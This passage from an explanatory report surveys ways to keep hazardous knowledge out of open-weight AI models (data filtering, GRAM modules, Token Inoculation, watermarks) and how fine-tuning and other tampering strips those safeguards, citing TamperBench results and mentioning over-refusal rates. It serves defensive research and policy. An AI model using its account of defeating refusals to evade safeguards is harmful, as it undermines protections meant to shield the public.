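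That probably depends on whether the developer removed the knowledge or only suppressed it. If the knowledge is gone, the attacker has to find accurate, specialised material and teach it to the model, and a person who can do that may not need the model's help. If it is only suppressed, retraining can also restore facts that the attacker did not supply, as it did with RMU, although the attacker in that test had most of the material. Xiao and colleagues cite research in which even fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless tasks undid unlearning. This is one reason for the interest in models that never learned the material, or that confine it to a removable module.

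Suppression is more useful to a company that keeps its model's weights private, because most of its users can only try jailbreaks, and CUT withstood the few that Li and colleagues tried. With an open-weight model, suppression hinders casual misusers only until someone with the necessary skill restores the knowledge and shares the modified model.

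## Filtered training data and removable knowledge modules

A developer can remove hazardous material from the pretraining data instead of making the model unlearn it later. Another option is to confine what the model learns from that material to a separate part of the model, then delete that part. Models trained on filtered data have withstood much more tampering than most models that were put through unlearning. But they can still acquire the missing knowledge through enough training on relevant text, and they can use hazardous information that someone puts in a prompt.

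### The Deep Ignorance experiment

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering by training several language models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the others on filtered data. All the models had the same design, with 6.9 billion weights, and each learned from 550 billion tokens of text, so any large difference between them probably came from the filtering.

The filter began with a keyword list. The researchers had an AI model pick out technical terms from about 15,000 papers on biology relevant to weapons. They kept a term only if those papers accounted for at least 40 per cent of its uses in their collection of biology papers, which left 6,178 terms. About 92 per cent of pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went into the training data. A classifier, a small language model trained to recognise the hazardous subjects, then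 read the rest and decided which to discard. Keyword searches take little computing and the classifier had to read only one document in twelve, so building and running the whole filter took 0.83 per cent of the computing used to train the model.

The researchers also tried a strong filter, which discarded every document with two or more listed terms without using the classifier. It removed 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 per cent of those in a shorter final stage, which used more scientific and instructional text. A weaker filter worked the same way during pretraining but added the classifier in the final stage.

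The team measured hazardous knowledge with biology questions from the WMDP benchmark. Always choosing the longest answer would get 46 per cent of the original questions right, so the researchers left out questions that other AI models could answer from the choices alone. In a second test, the model rated each answer without seeing the others. Guessing would score about 25 per cent on either test.

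| Filter | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, answers rated separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weaker | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

When the filtered models rated each answer separately, they scored about the same as guessing. On multiple choice, they scored nine or ten points above guessing, perhaps because they used other clues in the answers. The researchers also tested circuit breaking, which retrains a finished model so that hazardous text disrupts its internal activations. It worked about as well as filtering until someone tampered with the model.

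### Harmless documents that the filter removed

The keyword list flagged 98 per cent of the hazardous documents in a test collection, but most of the web documents it flagged were harmless. O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model check about 75,000 of these, and it classified only about 11 per cent as relevant. The strong filter discarded about 35 million pretraining documents, so if that sample was typical, roughly 30 million of them were harmless.

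Even with the classifier, the filter made some odd mistakes. It discarded the Wikipedia article on a 2020 college basketball tournament cancelled because of the coronavirus pandemic, and a news report on how a new variant might affect oil prices. It also discarded a review of whether infections contribute to Crohn's disease and an article about immune cells attacking transplanted lungs. Losing these last two matters more, because a medical researcher might well want a model that had read them. The filter's keywords included "bioinformatics", "memory B cells" and "inactivated vaccine", all common terms in biomedical research.

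General test scores can't show how much filtering reduces a model's usefulness to biologists. The average fell by half a point with the strong filter and rose by almost two points with the weaker one, so variation of this size could easily hide a small real loss. The team tested harmless biology with high-school and college questions and left out virology because it overlaps too much with the hazardous material, so a model could pass and still be a poor assistant to someone developing a vaccine.

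That person can remedy this by pasting the relevant papers into the prompt or fine-tuning the model on them, but both methods also work for a misuser.

### Filtering words instead of documents

A more precise filter would remove less of the knowledge that legitimate users need. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Such a filter could remove a phrase about salmonella from an article on hydroponic farming and keep the rest. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced that knowledge less than filtering documents did.

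Filtering medical tokens out of the training data could remove more medical ability than filtering out whole documents. With token filtering, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

Removing medical data from a model's training doesn't necessarily stop it from answering medical questions. When asked about dry lips, one filtered model answered that they could be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. The developer can train a filtered model to decline medical questions. This worked well for the models with medical tokens removed, which declined them about twice as often as an unfiltered model given the same training and still answered ordinary questions. The model with medical documents removed declined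 ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

### Further training on the missing subject

Filtering's most impressive result was that it was hard to undo. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on scientific papers about the hazardous subjects, and report that the filtered ones resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training. Safeguards added after pretraining had withstood less than a tenth as much. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but gave the filtered models no hazardous knowledge. A company could therefore adapt a filtered model for a harmless purpose without accidentally weakening this safeguard.

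Three hundred million tokens is still a small amount of text, about 1/1,800 of the models' original training data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the filtering in Deep Ignorance would cost less than $100 in computing. They assume the attacker already has suitable data, and note that some people would also lack the skill.

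Filtering's advantage over unlearning may also depend on the kind of filter. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, restoring medical ability took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after the unlearning method RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering, which O'Brien and colleagues used. The two teams studied different subjects and compared filtering with different safeguards, so their results don't contradict each other. Still, it is risky to assume that filtering always lasts ten times as long.

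Maiwald and colleagues found a similar pattern in protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. When the team removed viral proteins from the training data, the models became worse at predicting viral proteins and stayed about as good at predicting others. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost ability for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model, which had three billion weights. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a serious obstacle for much larger models.

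The team concluded that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the data that would restore the missing ability. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose a deliberative process for deciding which biological data are most open to misuse, so that developers don't each have to judge alone. They would restrict only those data and leave the vast majority easily accessible. But most of the relevant protein data are already public, so restrictions would work mainly on data not yet released.

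O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information to the filtered training data, using an AI model to rewrite the hazardous papers with errors. Models trained on these rewritten papers often scored higher on the hazardous questions than models trained only on the filtered data. The researchers suspect that the false papers still made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to pick out likely answers.

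### Information in the prompt or found by search

A model trained on filtered data can still use information given in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract.

Circuit breaking made models fail even when they were given the answer, so the researchers combined it with filtering. The combination gave the best protection overall, but it did not withstand an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

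This limit matters more now that chatbots routinely search the web. The researchers reply that anyone who could have the model search could also search without it, so the model adds little. That is a good answer for a single fact, but it is less convincing for a task that involves finding, understanding and combining dozens of papers, which is where a novice would need the most help. The experiment can't show how well a filtered model would do at such a task, because the researchers wanted questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract in hand.

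### Why filtering seemed to achieve little in gpt-oss

OpenAI filtered the training data of gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models released in August 2025, but saw much less benefit. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's own tests. OpenAI reused a filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material from an earlier model, GPT-4o, and also cut several biology datasets by about half.

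The team compared the larger gpt-oss model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. Once trained not to refuse, the two models did about equally well on biology. Wallace and colleagues concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins", and Casper and colleagues cite the result as a case of ineffective filtering.

This mainly tested the effect of halving the biology data, since that is the difference the team identifies between the two models. Halving is much weaker than removal, because a fact that appeared in 200 documents would still appear in about 100, which may be enough for a large model to learn it. The two models were also developed separately, so some other difference in training could have hidden a modest effect. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, trained the same model with and without the filter.

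The tests also measured different abilities. WMDP mostly tests factual knowledge, while OpenAI's tests included finding mistakes in laboratory procedures and working out why an experiment had failed, which depend more on general scientific reasoning. A filter aimed at weapons information would leave most of that reasoning in place.

Another possible explanation is size, because the larger gpt-oss model has about 120 billion weights and may learn more from whatever a filter misses. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering. Rathi and Radford, Maiwald and colleagues, and Roland and colleagues all found that filtering had more effect as models grew, which is encouraging, but none of their models had more than five billion weights.

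Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering works better for whole scientific fields than for niche topics, and that it does little to prevent general tendencies such as producing abusive text. A model may need particular documents to learn virology, but it can learn abusive language from almost any kind of text. A filter can also miss knowledge that a model works out from related data. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) nevertheless reports signs that Evo 2 had learned something about how dangerous different influenza viruses are. The evidence is limited because the researchers had only 37 examples to train the classifier they used to detect this knowledge.

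Companies could settle some of these questions by publishing more. Casper and colleagues say developers often don't disclose how much data they filtered. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the filtered material as "certain harmful data". It also reports that the company's safety advisers judged the larger model to be below OpenAI's "High" risk threshold in biology and chemistry, even after OpenAI tried to fine-tune it to be as dangerous as possible. OpenAI could therefore justify the release without showing that the filter worked.

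Mistakes in a filter are expensive to correct because a developer may discover them only after paying for the whole training run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments on pretraining data as costly, prone to error and slow to give results.

### How GRAM works

Filtering produces one model with a fixed set of knowledge. A company would have to pretrain two models to offer a version with virology for vaccine researchers and a version without it for everyone else. It would need 16 to offer every combination of four restricted subjects.

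Roland and colleagues, most of them at the research company AE Studio, worked with Anthropic on a way to get all these versions from one training run. They call it GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Their main experiment covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a harmless stand-in for specialised code.

Before training, the developer adds four small modules to every layer of the model, one for each subject, and labels the training text as general or as belonging to one of the subjects. When the model processes general text, training adjusts the shared weights, as it would in an ordinary model. Occasionally the procedure also switches on a random module, so that the shared weights work well with or without it.

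On virology text, the shared weights and the virology module work together to predict the next token, so the module can use the model's general knowledge of English and biology. Training then updates the virology module every time but the shared weights only some of the time. The other three modules stay off and do not change. Most virology-specific knowledge therefore accumulates in the virology module.

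The output of the modified part of each layer is a simple sum:

Output = C(x) + m₁M₁(x) + m₂M₂(x) + m₃M₃(x) + m₄M₄(x)

Here x is the input, C is the shared part and M₁ to M₄ are the modules. Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible configurations. The developer can also delete a module's weights.

In the main experiment in Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the shared weights learned from about half of the restricted text, although the paper's simplified account describes them as frozen while the model learns from that text. The developer can change this fraction. Increasing it makes the model better at virology when the module is on, but leaves more virology knowledge in the model after the module is removed.

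### How well GRAM worked

Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. They compared how well each model predicted text with how well an ordinary model did at different points in its training. A score of 0.6 means that the model predicted a kind of text as well as the ordinary model had after 60 per cent of its training. It doesn't mean that the model knew 60 per cent of the subject, because a model can predict much of a virology paper just by knowing English.

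In a preliminary experiment with children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on story topics whose modules were on, compared with 0.96 for separate models trained on filtered data. On one topic that both methods were meant to remove, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering scored 0.65. GRAM also came close to filtering on the four realistic subjects, and it stayed close as the models grew. It used a fifth of the computing needed to train five filtered models.

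GRAM did much better than filtering when labels were missing. With only half the training data labelled, it scored 0.60 on the removed subjects and filtering scored 0.85 (lower is better). Filtering treats an unlabelled virology paper as general text. GRAM keeps all the modules on for unlabelled text, and the researchers think a module already specialised in virology absorbs most of what the model learns from such a paper. This could be a considerable advantage, because labels from a keyword list are so unreliable.

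A simpler method was nearly as good as GRAM in most tests. It trains the model on general text and then trains a small add-on for each restricted subject. But unlike GRAM's modules, these add-ons interfered with one another when several were on at once.

The evidence that GRAM resists tampering is weaker than the evidence for filtering. The simulated attacker fine-tuned the model on only about half a million tokens, about 1/600 of the amount used in Deep Ignorance. The researchers expect a larger attack to recover some of the removed knowledge. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the fine-tuning that turns a newly pretrained model into a chatbot.

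They also did not test whether the models could carry out real tasks, such as planning an experiment or finding a flaw in a program. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

### Who would check the users

As with the permits for specially denatured alcohol, someone has to decide who may have the less restricted version. Wybitul proposes identity checks, for which AI companies could use existing systems such as commercial services and researchers' ORCID identifiers. An identity check reveals little about a person's intentions, and anyone can register for an ORCID identifier. Wybitul expects such checks mainly to deter some misusers and to help investigators after misuse occurs.

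A biosafety certificate is better evidence, but not every country issues one. Wybitul recognises that this could exclude legitimate researchers and proposes that companies approve them individually in the meantime. Companies would also hold records linking people's names to sensitive questions, which could leak or be used for surveillance.

Most customers would notice little difference. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens, however basic, would affect 0.85 per cent of queries. One existing filter for harmful content already refuses about 0.5 per cent of queries by mistake.

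An AI company is in some ways a worse gatekeeper than a tax authority, because it earns money from the customers it approves and has no legal power to inspect their laboratories. But a company that runs the model on its own servers can see every question and close an account immediately. Tax officials could not track every gallon, and permit holders diverted a great deal of alcohol during Prohibition.

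O'Brien and colleagues suggest another way to serve vetted users, which uses filtering's main weakness. The company could give everyone the same filtered model and let only trusted users connect it to a database of restricted papers. This might suit a virologist who needs particular facts, but it would probably work less well for one who needs a model that understands the subject deeply.

### What happens if the full version leaks

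A vetted customer who uses a model through the company's servers never receives the weights, so can't leak them. But the company has to keep the complete GRAM model, and a thief who copied it could switch on every module. Switching a module off therefore restricts customers, but only deleting it can guard against theft.

Roland and colleagues suggest that a developer could delete the sensitive modules before releasing a model's weights. But if the developer kept copies for trusted customers, anyone who obtained the virology module could attach it to the public model and share the result, without training data or much computing. The module would be a small file. In the model with 800 million weights, each module had 49 million, about 6 per cent of the total. A separately trained filtered model doesn't have this weakness because it has no matching module, so a thief would need a complete unfiltered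 model.

If someone stole a database of restricted papers, they could read it or use it with any capable model. Stealing only the filtered model would give them little hazardous knowledge.

### Subjects that are hard to separate

Lisp was probably an easy subject to isolate, because it is rare and the researchers had removed it from the general training data. Viral proteins also separated fairly cleanly in Maiwald and colleagues' models. Rathi and Radford tried to protect the neighbouring subject of biology when they removed medical tokens, but their models' biology scores fell slightly.

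Cybersecurity is likely to be much harder. GRAM's cybersecurity module learned from academic papers, while the shared weights learned from ordinary computer code. Deleting the module removes much of what it learned from the papers, but the model can presumably still read a program and notice a mistake in it, an ability useful for both attack and repair. Roland and colleagues accept that when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, no method may be able to separate them cleanly.

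Nuclear physics may be easier because many of the details specific to weapons are unlikely to be in anyone's training data. Reactor engineers and weapon designers use much of the same physics, but governments keep those details secret.

Virology falls between these cases. A developer can remove facts about particular viruses, but many of the laboratory techniques for working with them are used throughout modern biology. The keyword list in Deep Ignorance included T4 DNA ligase, an enzyme that biologists routinely use to join pieces of DNA. Filtering out documents about it makes a model less useful to a student cloning a harmless gene, but keeping them lets the model teach the technique to anyone.

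## Marking, testing and regulating released models

Any safeguard inside a model can fail after release, so developers and regulators also need ways to test models before release, trace them afterwards and hold someone responsible. Watermarks and similar methods can help people recognise a model or its output, but they don't prevent misuse. Researchers can now measure how well refusals survive tampering, and every model in one large comparison did badly. Few developers publish such tests, and the main European, Californian and Chinese rules set no measurable limit on what a tampered model may do.

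### Marks in a model's output

A watermark in AI-generated text is a hidden statistical pattern. In one common design, the program that runs the model slightly favours a secretly chosen half of the vocabulary at each word. A reader notices nothing, but someone who knows the secret can count the favoured words. An ordinary passage of 200 words would contain about 100 of them. The chance of it containing 140 or more is less than one in ten million.

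A watermark resembles a gas odorant, except that someone who makes a fake news photograph has a reason to remove it, and with an open-weight model they often can. Casper and colleagues explain that some watermarks depend on the program that chooses each word, which users can replace. Developers can build other watermarks into the weights, but ordinary changes such as compression, fine-tuning or merging two models can make these undetectable. Tse and colleagues conclude that nobody can reliably enforce the labelling of AI-generated content once a model's weights are public.

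Even a permanent watermark would help only when the output reaches someone who wants to check it, such as a newspaper editor with a suspicious photograph. It wouldn't help when someone asks a model about a virus, because no one else sees the answer.

### Finding out where a model came from

Developers can also mark the model itself, for example by training it to give an unusual response to a secret prompt or by adding a faint pattern to its weights. Anyone who knows the secret can then check whether a model on a website is a copy.

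Researchers can sometimes trace the origin of a model that has no mark. A fine-tuned copy's weights stay close to its parent's, whereas models trained separately normally start from different random weights and end up with unrelated ones. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests based on this difference, and a method that reconstructs a family tree of models from their weights alone.

A model's ancestry matters because its restrictions tend to get lost as people modify and share it. Tse and colleagues note that altered versions uploaded to hosting platforms do not reliably keep the original's conditions of use. According to the Centre for Future Generations, hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards appeared after OpenAI released it. A hosting platform could use ancestry tests to find and remove such versions.

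The number of models makes it hard to trace a model's ancestry. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face in July 2025. Comparing each with 50 possible parents would take more than ten million tests. Current methods are also less reliable when a model was merged from several parents or trained on another model's answers, or when someone has disguised its origin. Testers never see copies kept on private computers. Ancestry tests can make anonymous misuse riskier and help investigators afterwards, but the harm may already have happened by then.

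Cryptographers are working on a different kind of record, called proof of training. It would let a developer prove that it trained a model in a certain way, for example without a particular set of hazardous documents. An inspector could then check the training method, as tax laboratories check denatured alcohol against an approved formula. The proofs still require far too much computation for models trained on trillions of pieces of data, and proving that a developer followed a method doesn't guarantee that the method works.

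### Marking hazardous sentences during training

*Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) presents Token Inoculation, a method that controls what a model will answer by tagging hazardous sentences in its training data instead of deleting them.

The researchers at NAVER AI Lab start with a finished model and continue training it on biology papers. They put a special token before each sentence that a program scores as hazardous, about 40 per cent of the sentences in the main experiment. They then fine-tune the model to answer hazardous questions when the token is present and refuse them when it is absent. The company running the model doesn't give customers the token, so the model should refuse their hazardous questions.

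Lee and colleagues argue that teaching a model the answers it must refuse to give can help it judge more precisely which questions to refuse. To test this, they varied the share of correct answers in the hazardous training questions from 30 to 100 per cent. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge were generally better at refusing hazardous questions without also refusing ordinary virology questions. The correlation was moderate, at 0.54 across 24 training runs.

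The table gives their results on five models, with the unlearning method RMU for comparison. Hazardous biology is the WMDP score in per cent, where lower is better. General knowledge is an average of MMLU scores in biology, virology and subjects outside science and technology.

| Model | Hazardous biology: original | Token Inoculation | RMU | General knowledge: original | Token Inoculation | RMU |
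|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.2 | 17.9 | 22.9 | 79.7 | 74.2 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.8 | 26.4 | 33.5 | 75.8 | 71.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64.6 | 17.4 | 28.0 | 63.9 | 49.8 | 56.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 71.8 | 30.2 | 37.0 | 71.9 | 56.2 | 51.6 |
| Phi-4-14B | 75.8 | 22.1 | 29.7 | 73.2 | 74.1 | 52.0 |

Token Inoculation reduced the hazardous score more than RMU did on all five models, and preserved more general knowledge on four of them. But the headline result, a hazardous score of about 18 per cent with 93 per cent of general knowledge retained, comes from the largest Qwen model. The Llama model and the smallest Qwen model retained only about 78 per cent of their general knowledge.

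Virologists would still notice more refusals after Token Inoculation. The largest Qwen model refused 30 per cent of ordinary virology questions asked without answer choices, compared with 48 per cent after similar training without the tagged answers. The original model refused none.

Lee and colleagues did not test whether the safeguard survives changes to the weights. They assume that a company keeps the weights on its own servers, and say that an open-weight release would need additional defences. Their method, like the secret key that gave military receivers the accurate GPS signal, works only while one party controls access. People who run the model themselves control everything that goes into it, and the training is designed to keep the hazardous knowledge in the model.

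### What a test of an unchanged model misses

After Token Inoculation, the largest Qwen model scored below chance on hazardous biology questions because refusals count as wrong answers. Someone who saw only the score might conclude that the model lacked the knowledge. Unlearning can give the same impression, since some unlearned models score close to chance until someone retrains them.

Wrong answers can also be dangerous. When the hazardous questions came without answer choices, the RMU version got 91 per cent of them wrong and refused almost none. But AI judges found usable hazardous details, such as procedures or quantities, in 13.8 per cent of its responses, compared with 6.9 per cent after Token Inoculation.

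A refusal rate measures how often a model declines to answer, but not whether it could give a useful answer. The rate also depends on how hard the tester tries. In July 2026 the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point tested 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, by asking each question once without following up. The researchers describe their figures as a lower bound, because an ordinary user would rephrase the question within minutes.

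FAR.AI's *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* calculates a model's effective dangerous ability by multiplying its score on hazardous questions by the share of harmful requests it complies with. Suppose a model answers 70 per cent of the questions correctly and complies with 5 per cent of the requests. Its effective dangerous ability is 3.5 per cent. If someone removes the safeguards and compliance rises to 95 per cent, the figure becomes 66.5 per cent. A test of knowledge alone would miss this change, because the model still answers 70 per cent of the questions correctly. The safety gap is the difference between the two ability figures, and Tse and colleagues cite evidence that it widens as models get larger.

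### TamperBench

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results behind the University of Waterloo's announcement that its researchers could tamper with all 21 models they tested. The models had up to eight billion weights, and five were versions of one Llama model, each with extra defences.

The team used nine kinds of tampering. Two imitated a developer who fine-tunes a model on harmless data, six used harmful data, and one changed the model's internal activations while it was running. For each combination of model and method, an automated search tried 40 settings, for more than 7,500 trials in all. Trying many settings matters because a defence can look strong if the tester chooses poor ones.

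TamperBench scores each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing the answer is. The researchers also gave each model 560 general-knowledge questions and discarded any tampered version whose score had fallen by more than a tenth. Without that limit, the search could produce a model that complies with every request but answers few questions correctly. One Qwen model's general-knowledge score fell from 59 to 18 per cent when the search selected only for harmful answers.

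Every model scored above 0.74 under the most effective method that met the limit. Undefended models with seven or eight billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion weights gave similar results, so size alone did not protect them. Fine-tuning on harmless data also made models more likely to help with harmful requests, but the effect was much smaller.

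Most defences made little difference. TAR, which trains a model against simulated tampering, reduced the worst score by 0.12. But before any tampering, the TAR model scored 18 per cent on general knowledge, compared with about 45 per cent for the undefended model. Part of that drop came from the model not following the required answer format.

The researchers also applied seven defences themselves to three models, and none withstood the full set of methods without losing much of its usefulness. Some did better against deliberately weak tampering, with at most 64 training steps and very little harmful data. In that test, Booster cut a Qwen model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. It failed against stronger tampering, so a developer could make it look excellent by reporting only the weak test.

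A model that scores 0.74 may still be unable to help someone make a weapon, because its answers can be specific and convincing but wrong. TamperBench also has no known danger threshold comparable to the concentration at which gas explodes. The study tested only safeguards that rely on refusals, so it provides no evidence about models that never learned the hazardous material.

### How often developers publish tampering tests

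Casper and colleagues examined what developers had published about ten of the most downloaded language-model families of 2025. By October of that year, the developers of six had mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, but only the developer of gpt-oss had reported a tampering test. The researchers knew of no other leading open-weight model with one. Developers may have run tests without publishing them.

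Like OpenAI, the American company Thinking Machines has tested its open-weight models by training versions of them to comply with harmful requests. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in July 2026, reports that these versions of Inkling and Inkling-Small gave no new help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, compared with existing open models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release, but the company did the fine-tuning study itself.

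Such testing still seems rare. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four evaluation practices the paper proposes for open-weight models, and most met none.

Some developers test their models for danger but don't test what happens after someone tampers with them. Meta took this approach with an open-weight coding model in 2025, assuming that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is weak when one expert can remove a model's safeguards and share the modified version with everyone else.

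OpenAI and Thinking Machines justified their releases partly by comparing them with models already available. Wallace and colleagues found that the tampered gpt-oss was less capable overall than OpenAI's closed model o3, and that it matched or slightly exceeded the best existing open models on biology tests. The comparison is reasonable because someone intent on misuse can always switch to another model. But if every developer may go slightly beyond the last release, the accepted level of danger keeps rising. If each release were 5 per cent more dangerous than the one before, no single step would look alarming, but the danger would double in about 15 releases.

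### Proposals for releasing models in stages

Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open a model only as far as they can demonstrate its safety. Most models could stay open. For the riskiest models with clear scientific value, only researchers with suitable credentials could download the weights. Some medical databases already restrict access this way. Other users could experiment in a controlled environment without receiving the weights. Government AI safety institutes would lead the work on thresholds and tests.

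Thinking Machines describes releasing a model in stages, starting with limited access through the developer's servers. The developer might then let the public use the model under monitoring, let vetted users fine-tune it through a hosted service, and eventually release the weights. The stages would give defenders time to repair weak systems before attackers got the model. Thinking Machines sells a hosted fine-tuning service, so it would benefit from this arrangement. It admits that it has not settled what evidence would justify each step or what should stop the process.

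Casper and colleagues discuss a more technical intermediate step, in which users run most of a model on their own computers and the developer keeps a few layers on its servers. This split would make the model slower, and researchers don't yet know how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing layers.

The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 gives developers a decision for each level of risk:

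| Zone | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Green | Release the weights, with documentation and some monitoring |
| Yellow | Restrict access or release the model in stages |
| Red | Suspend the release and evaluate the model again |

Developers choose a zone by considering where people might use the model, who might misuse it, what a skilled person could make it do after tampering, and how well society could cope. Under the framework, worst-case tampering tests are necessary before release. The framework also recommends a stricter limit for open-weight models than for closed ones with the same abilities, because the developer can't restrict access later.

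These four factors do not produce a numerical score, and Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment", so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones. If a model is found after release to belong in the red zone, only measures such as removing it from hosting websites remain.

A staged release gives outsiders time to find problems, but it doesn't make the final version harder to tamper with. Its value depends on whether the developer is willing to halt the release, and a company that has promised its customers open weights has good commercial reasons to continue.

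### What the law requires

The European Union has the most detailed binding rules. The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, with additional evaluations for the most advanced models, according to *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, 2026). Releasing the weights does not remove those additional duties, which Tse and colleagues list as evaluating the model, testing it with adversarial methods, reporting serious incidents and protecting it against cyberattacks. A voluntary Code of Practice helps companies comply. Özcan and colleagues note that the code describes misuse as hard to monitor after an open release and emphasises safeguards and documentation beforehand.

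The European rules can also apply to someone who modifies a model, if the change is large enough. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest a threshold of one-third of the computing power used to train the original. People can remove a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of that, so those who do will usually fall below the threshold.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, report on their assessment of catastrophic risks when they release a new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. A violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. The law covers models that others can copy and modify, but as passed it does not specify a tampering test. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025.

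China's 2023 measures on generative AI services apply to open and closed models alike. Özcan and colleagues found that the measures deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. In more recent guidance, TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, addresses open models directly. According to Tse and colleagues, the committee asks developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users about risks and state which uses they prohibit.

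TC260 also set a numerical standard in its 2024 security requirements for public AI services, under which a model should refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it ought to refuse. Compliance is easy to check, but the test covers only the unmodified model. Every model in TamperBench might pass at release and fail after someone fine-tuned it.

### What a measurable AI standard would need

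The American gas rule specifies a danger and a measurable threshold but lets the company choose the odorant. An AI rule could similarly let developers choose filtering, unlearning or another method, as long as the model meets the threshold.

The rule would first have to name a specific threat, because "catastrophic risk" is too broad to test. A regulator could, for example, use a harmless virus as a stand-in to test whether a model helps people without laboratory training grow a dangerous one.

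The rule would then need a threshold that accounts for the effort spent on tampering, since enough effort can defeat any safeguard. For example, it might give an outside team two weeks and $10,000 of computing to make the model as dangerous as possible. The model would pass if novices using the altered version had a success rate on the laboratory task no more than five percentage points higher than novices with a search engine. Those numbers are arbitrary, which is the main weakness of the comparison with gas. Physics determines when methane explodes, but nobody knows how much help from a model makes an attack likely.

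The test would also cost much more than sniffing gas. If 10 per cent of the novices succeeded with a search engine, the regulator would need roughly 1,400 volunteers to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 15 per cent. Quizzes and automated scores are cheaper, but someone would have to show that they predict what people can do in a laboratory. A gas company can test its gas every year and add more odorant if necessary, but a developer can't strengthen a model that people have already downloaded. The original threshold would therefore have to allow for cheaper computing and better tampering methods later.

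An inspector would need access to the weights because, as the UK AI Security Institute points out, auditors who can only send questions and read answers cannot assess the risks from modifying a model. Inspectors would also need enough independence to recommend against a release. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method for its tampering tests on gpt-oss, but did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it, a decision OpenAI made itself.

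Finally, the rule would need a penalty large enough to outweigh the benefits of an early release. The AI Act allows developers of general-purpose models to be fined up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The prospect of a fine can influence an established company before it releases a model, but it has much less effect on someone who strips a model of its safeguards and shares it anonymously.

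## What it costs to undo an alteration

Besides risking a fine, a bootlegger who removes the additives from denatured alcohol needs equipment, chemicals and somewhere to hide the alcohol. Someone who wants to strip a model of its safeguards needs computing power, skill and perhaps training data. Some of these costs arise only once, while others recur with every unit.

### When undoing an alteration pays

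Undoing an alteration pays when the total gain is larger than the total cost:

g × n > F + c × n + P

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| g | Gain per unit: what the person earns or saves on each gallon, tablet or copy |
| n | Number of units |
| F | Fixed cost: what the person spends before the first unit, such as the price of equipment or a chemist's fee |
| c | Cost per unit: what it costs to process, move and hide each one |
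| P | Expected penalty: the chance of getting caught multiplied by the punishment, in money |

If c is larger than g, every unit loses money, so undoing the alteration never pays. If g is larger, undoing it pays once n exceeds (F + P) ÷ (g − c).

A government can try to change any of these terms. A better denaturant raises c, closer inspection raises P, and a lower tax reduces g. With odorized gas, g is already close to zero. The formula applies to people who plan ahead and count their costs, not to a toddler who finds a bottle of antifreeze.

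### A worked example with alcohol

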